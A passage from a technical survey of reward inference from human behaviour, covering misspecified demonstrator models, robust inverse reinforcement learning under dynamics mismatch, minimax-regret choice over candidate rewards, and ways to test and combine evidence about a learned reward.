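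Among the networks, those that learned the biases did best on average, but all of them could only approximate planning. When the demonstrators' behaviour had no noise, an exact planner did better than any network, even though it wrongly assumed that the biased demonstrators were perfect. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, but not for noisy ones. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than the networks that learned biases, though an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better.

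When the second method's network didn't start by imitating a perfect planner, the average return fell to 3%. The method ruled out explanations like those in the first table by assuming that people are nearly optimal.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling how the person plans. The paper reports nearly the best achievable results on an earlier benchmark of imperfect behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, the method inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were arbitrarily poor. It handles biases that nobody has identified, but only if the behaviour it later interprets comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

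Other work assumes less about the demonstrator but still makes some assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives methods for inferring a reward shared by several experts, along with each expert's discount factor. It reports that the data determine both in many applications. They couldn't in the two-state problem, because each additional expert provides one more equation but also adds an unknown discount factor. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the demonstrator improves with experience, either approaching a Boltzmann-rational policy or making mistakes whose average loss of reward shrinks to zero. This can give guarantees for beginners, but not for someone who never drops a bad habit.

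### Allowing for a mismatch in the dynamics

Another approach is to keep a simple behavioural model and make the learner less sensitive to its errors. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, did this for an expert and a learner who act under different dynamics, such as drivers of two cars with different technical characteristics. The learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics. It uses the maximum causal entropy model and looks for a reward whose policy visits each state as often in the learner's environment as the expert did in the expert's own.

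Viano and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state. A learner that matches the expert's visits will therefore earn the same true return as the expert, even if it infers the wrong reward. But the expert may have earned less than was possible in the learner's environment. Compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, the learner loses at most

γ × (largest absolute reward) × d / (1 − γ)²

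where d measures the difference in dynamics. It is the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, for whichever state and action has the largest sum. If the rewards are between −1 and 1 and one percentage point of probability moves from one next state to another, d is 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the learner can lose at most 1.8 out of a range of 20. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 out of 200, which guarantees almost nothing.

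This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error in the dynamics can make the inferred reward very wrong. The bound is on the learner's performance in one environment, and its policy can do well there even if the reward is badly wrong.

One of their examples shows how the loss arises. An agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second to a bad state, with a reward of −1 at every later step. The expert always takes the first action, but in its environment that action leads to the bad state one time in ten. In the learner's environment the first action never fails, so the learner can match how often the expert visits each state only by deliberately choosing the second action one time in ten. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected return is then 7.2 instead of 9.

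The robust version adds an imaginary opponent that takes control of the agent with some fixed probability and makes the worst available move. The learner looks for a reward under which the agent and the opponent together match the expert's visits. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time, its moves account for all the visits to the bad state, so the agent learns to take the first action every time. When the agent then runs without the opponent, it earns the full 9.

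This example suits the method unusually well because the expert's accidents are exactly what the opponent would do, and the opponent's strength matches their frequency. In general, the robust method has a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one because its bound includes an extra term that grows with the opponent's strength.

In simulated grids, the ordinary method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed close to a learner given the true reward. The main results use the best of several opponent strengths, which a user wouldn't know in advance. An opponent that is too weak gives little protection, and one that is too strong lowers the return somewhat, so a user needs a rough estimate of how large the mismatch is. The method addresses misspecified dynamics, but it produces a policy for one environment, not a more accurate account of what the expert wants.

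When the rationality parameter is uncertain, a simpler precaution is to assume slightly too much noise. In gridworld experiments, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower rationality parameter than the true one. This supports similar advice from Ghosal and colleagues.

### Choosing under a set of possible rewards

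*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends worst-case planning to other uses of a learned reward. The learner makes whichever choice has the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. Before deployment, the user can also use this loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

Suppose two reward functions fit the data. One gives three actions rewards of (1, 0, 0), and the other gives them (0.9, 1, 0). The best action differs between the two, so the ambiguity fails Skalse and colleagues' test. But taking the first action loses at most 0.1, which may be acceptable. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better, but this would lose 0.5 if the first reward function is true. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss takes the first action 91% of the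 time and loses at most 0.091.

This approach also helps when the discount factor changes. In the earlier example where the reward for collecting was between −200 and 200, always waiting could lose 1.2 at a discount factor of 0.91, but waiting 70% of the time loses at most 0.84.

Lazzati and Metelli tested an algorithm that estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that fit the evidence and reports the midpoint. In their simulation, the true difference was 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The data didn't show which policy the person preferred, as the reported range makes clear by including both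 negative and positive values.

If the learner has to provide a single reward for somebody else to optimise, the safest choice may be one that doesn't fit the data. Suppose two candidate rewards fit the data, and they assign the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5) to three actions. Optimising the wrong candidate loses 1. A reward that makes the third action best loses only 0.5 in either case, although that action isn't the best under either candidate.

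#### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Lazzati and Metelli measure loss in planning by regret. Much other work on robust planning instead maximises the worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions when the reward is uncertain, and gets the best worst-case return by taking each action half the time.

Worst-case return is a poor criterion for rewards inferred from behaviour, because behaviour doesn't determine their overall level. Suppose there are two actions, and the candidate rewards for them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mixing the actions evenly both maximises worst-case return and minimises worst-case regret. Now add 100 to both rewards in the second candidate, which doesn't change the behaviour it predicts. An agent that maximises worst-case return will now always take the first action, because the first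 candidate gives the lower return whatever the agent does. An agent that minimises worst-case regret will still mix the actions evenly.

#### When the true reward is outside the set

The guarantee relies on the true reward being in the set, and a false behavioural model can exclude that reward. A learner that mistakes the habitual demonstrator for a Boltzmann-rational one finds that waiting is better by 0.8 under every reward that fits. Its robust choice is therefore to wait every time, which is wrong every time even though the calculated worst-case loss is zero.

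Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a stricter behavioural model lowers the loss we can calculate but may increase the loss from misspecification, which we can't calculate. They consider this acceptable if the model seems realistic enough, but the calculated loss provides no evidence of how realistic the model is.

Villin and colleagues note that bounds on the rewards can cause the same problem if they exclude the rescaled reward that a wrong rationality parameter produces.

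A learner can limit the damage from a wrong behavioural model by inferring rewards under several models and choosing the policy whose largest expected loss, relative to the best option under each reward, is smallest. Suppose a demonstrator values a gamble at 2, and the gamble yields nothing if it fails. If it is unclear whether the demonstrator thinks the gamble succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, the inferred reward for success is 4 or 2.5. If the gamble really succeeds half the time, it is worth 2 or 1.25, compared with 1.5 for a safe option. Taking the gamble with probability 2/3 limits the expected loss to 0.17 under either reward. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same criterion for sets of environments that may differ in both rewards and dynamics.

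A still weaker assumption is that the demonstrator's policy achieves a return within t of the best possible. This can include the habitual demonstrator, but it makes the learner very cautious. If the demonstrator waits 69% of the time, waiting can be better by at most t/0.31 or worse by at most t/0.69. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss then also waits 69% of the time and can lose up to t. A learner that chooses this policy copies the demonstrator and cannot correct any mistakes.

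#### Language models

A company that trains a model from human comparisons can allow for errors in the learned reward without knowing their cause. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to minimise worst-case regret over all rewards within some distance of the learned one. It proves that, if the policy can take any form, this problem can be solved separately for each prompt.

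Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all rewards within some distance of the fitted one can address both ambiguity and misspecification, but only if that distance is large enough. In the earlier example of annotators who disagree, the fitted reward was 0.41 higher for reply A, although reply B was better by 3.4 on average. To include the true averages, the company would have to allow the fitted reward for each reply to be wrong by about 1.9. The chosen policy would then write A 55% of the time and lose 1.9 on average relative to always writing B, compared with a loss of 3.4 for always writing A. The comparisons give no reason to expect such a large error.

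### Testing the reward and combining evidence

Testing a learned reward by whether it predicts new behaviour can be misleading, as Shah and colleagues' results show. They used the inferred rewards and behavioural models to predict a perfect demonstrator's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved.

| Learner | Correct predictions | Return from the inferred reward |
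|---|---|---|
| Network that does not start near-optimal | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that starts near-optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Learners that predicted behaviour better inferred worse rewards. The prediction scores depend partly on chance, because several actions are often equally good. But the first network clearly learned to predict behaviour without learning what the demonstrator wanted.

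*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a false behavioural model from a statistical model too inflexible to represent the behaviour. Poor predictions can reveal that the statistical model is too inflexible, but they may not reveal that the behavioural model is false.

Testing the behavioural model on tasks with known rewards is more informative. Suppose researchers tell the habitual demonstrator that taking earns a reward of 2 and waiting leads to a total of 1, and the demonstrator still waits 69% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that waiting is better, which the researchers know is wrong. The test checks for misspecification directly, but it assumes that people have the same habits when they pursue their own goals.

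#### Using sources with different weaknesses

A researcher who doesn't know a person's reward can learn more by combining demonstrations with comparisons, because they leave different things ambiguous. For example, a gamble might end in winning or losing, while declining it guarantees safety. If annotators never make mistakes, their rankings of these three outcomes don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A perfect demonstrator who takes the gamble shows that it is, but not whether losing is worse than safety, which the rankings do show.

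Lazzati and Metelli combine sources by keeping only the rewards that fit all of them. This reduces ambiguity if the learner has the right model for every source, but a wrong model for one can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the learner infers from demonstrations that waiting is better by between 0.4 and 1.2, and from comparisons that the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5. Only values from 0.4 to 0.5 fit both. But if the demonstrations reflect habit, the true difference could be −0.3, which the combined range excludes.

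If no reward fits both sources, and there is enough data to rule out sampling error, at least one behavioural model must be false, but the conflict doesn't show which. A more cautious learner could keep every reward that fits either source, which in this example gives a range from −0.5 to 1.2. This range contains the true reward if either model is right. Waiting 71% of the time then loses at most 0.35, while a learner that trusted the narrow range would always wait and could lose 0.5.

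Two sets of demonstrations from the same person may need different models of that person's behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a robot that asks for extra demonstrations about features the person may have overlooked, such as how close it passes to a table. The paper assumes that both sets of demonstrations come from the same reward, but gives each set its own rationality parameters, one for every feature. In the extra demonstrations, the parameters are high for the features the robot asked about and low for the others. The robot can then learn how close to pass to the table without treating the person's inattention to other features as a preference. But if the person ignores the request and is still careless about the distance from the table, the robot will treat that distance as strong evidence of what the person wants.
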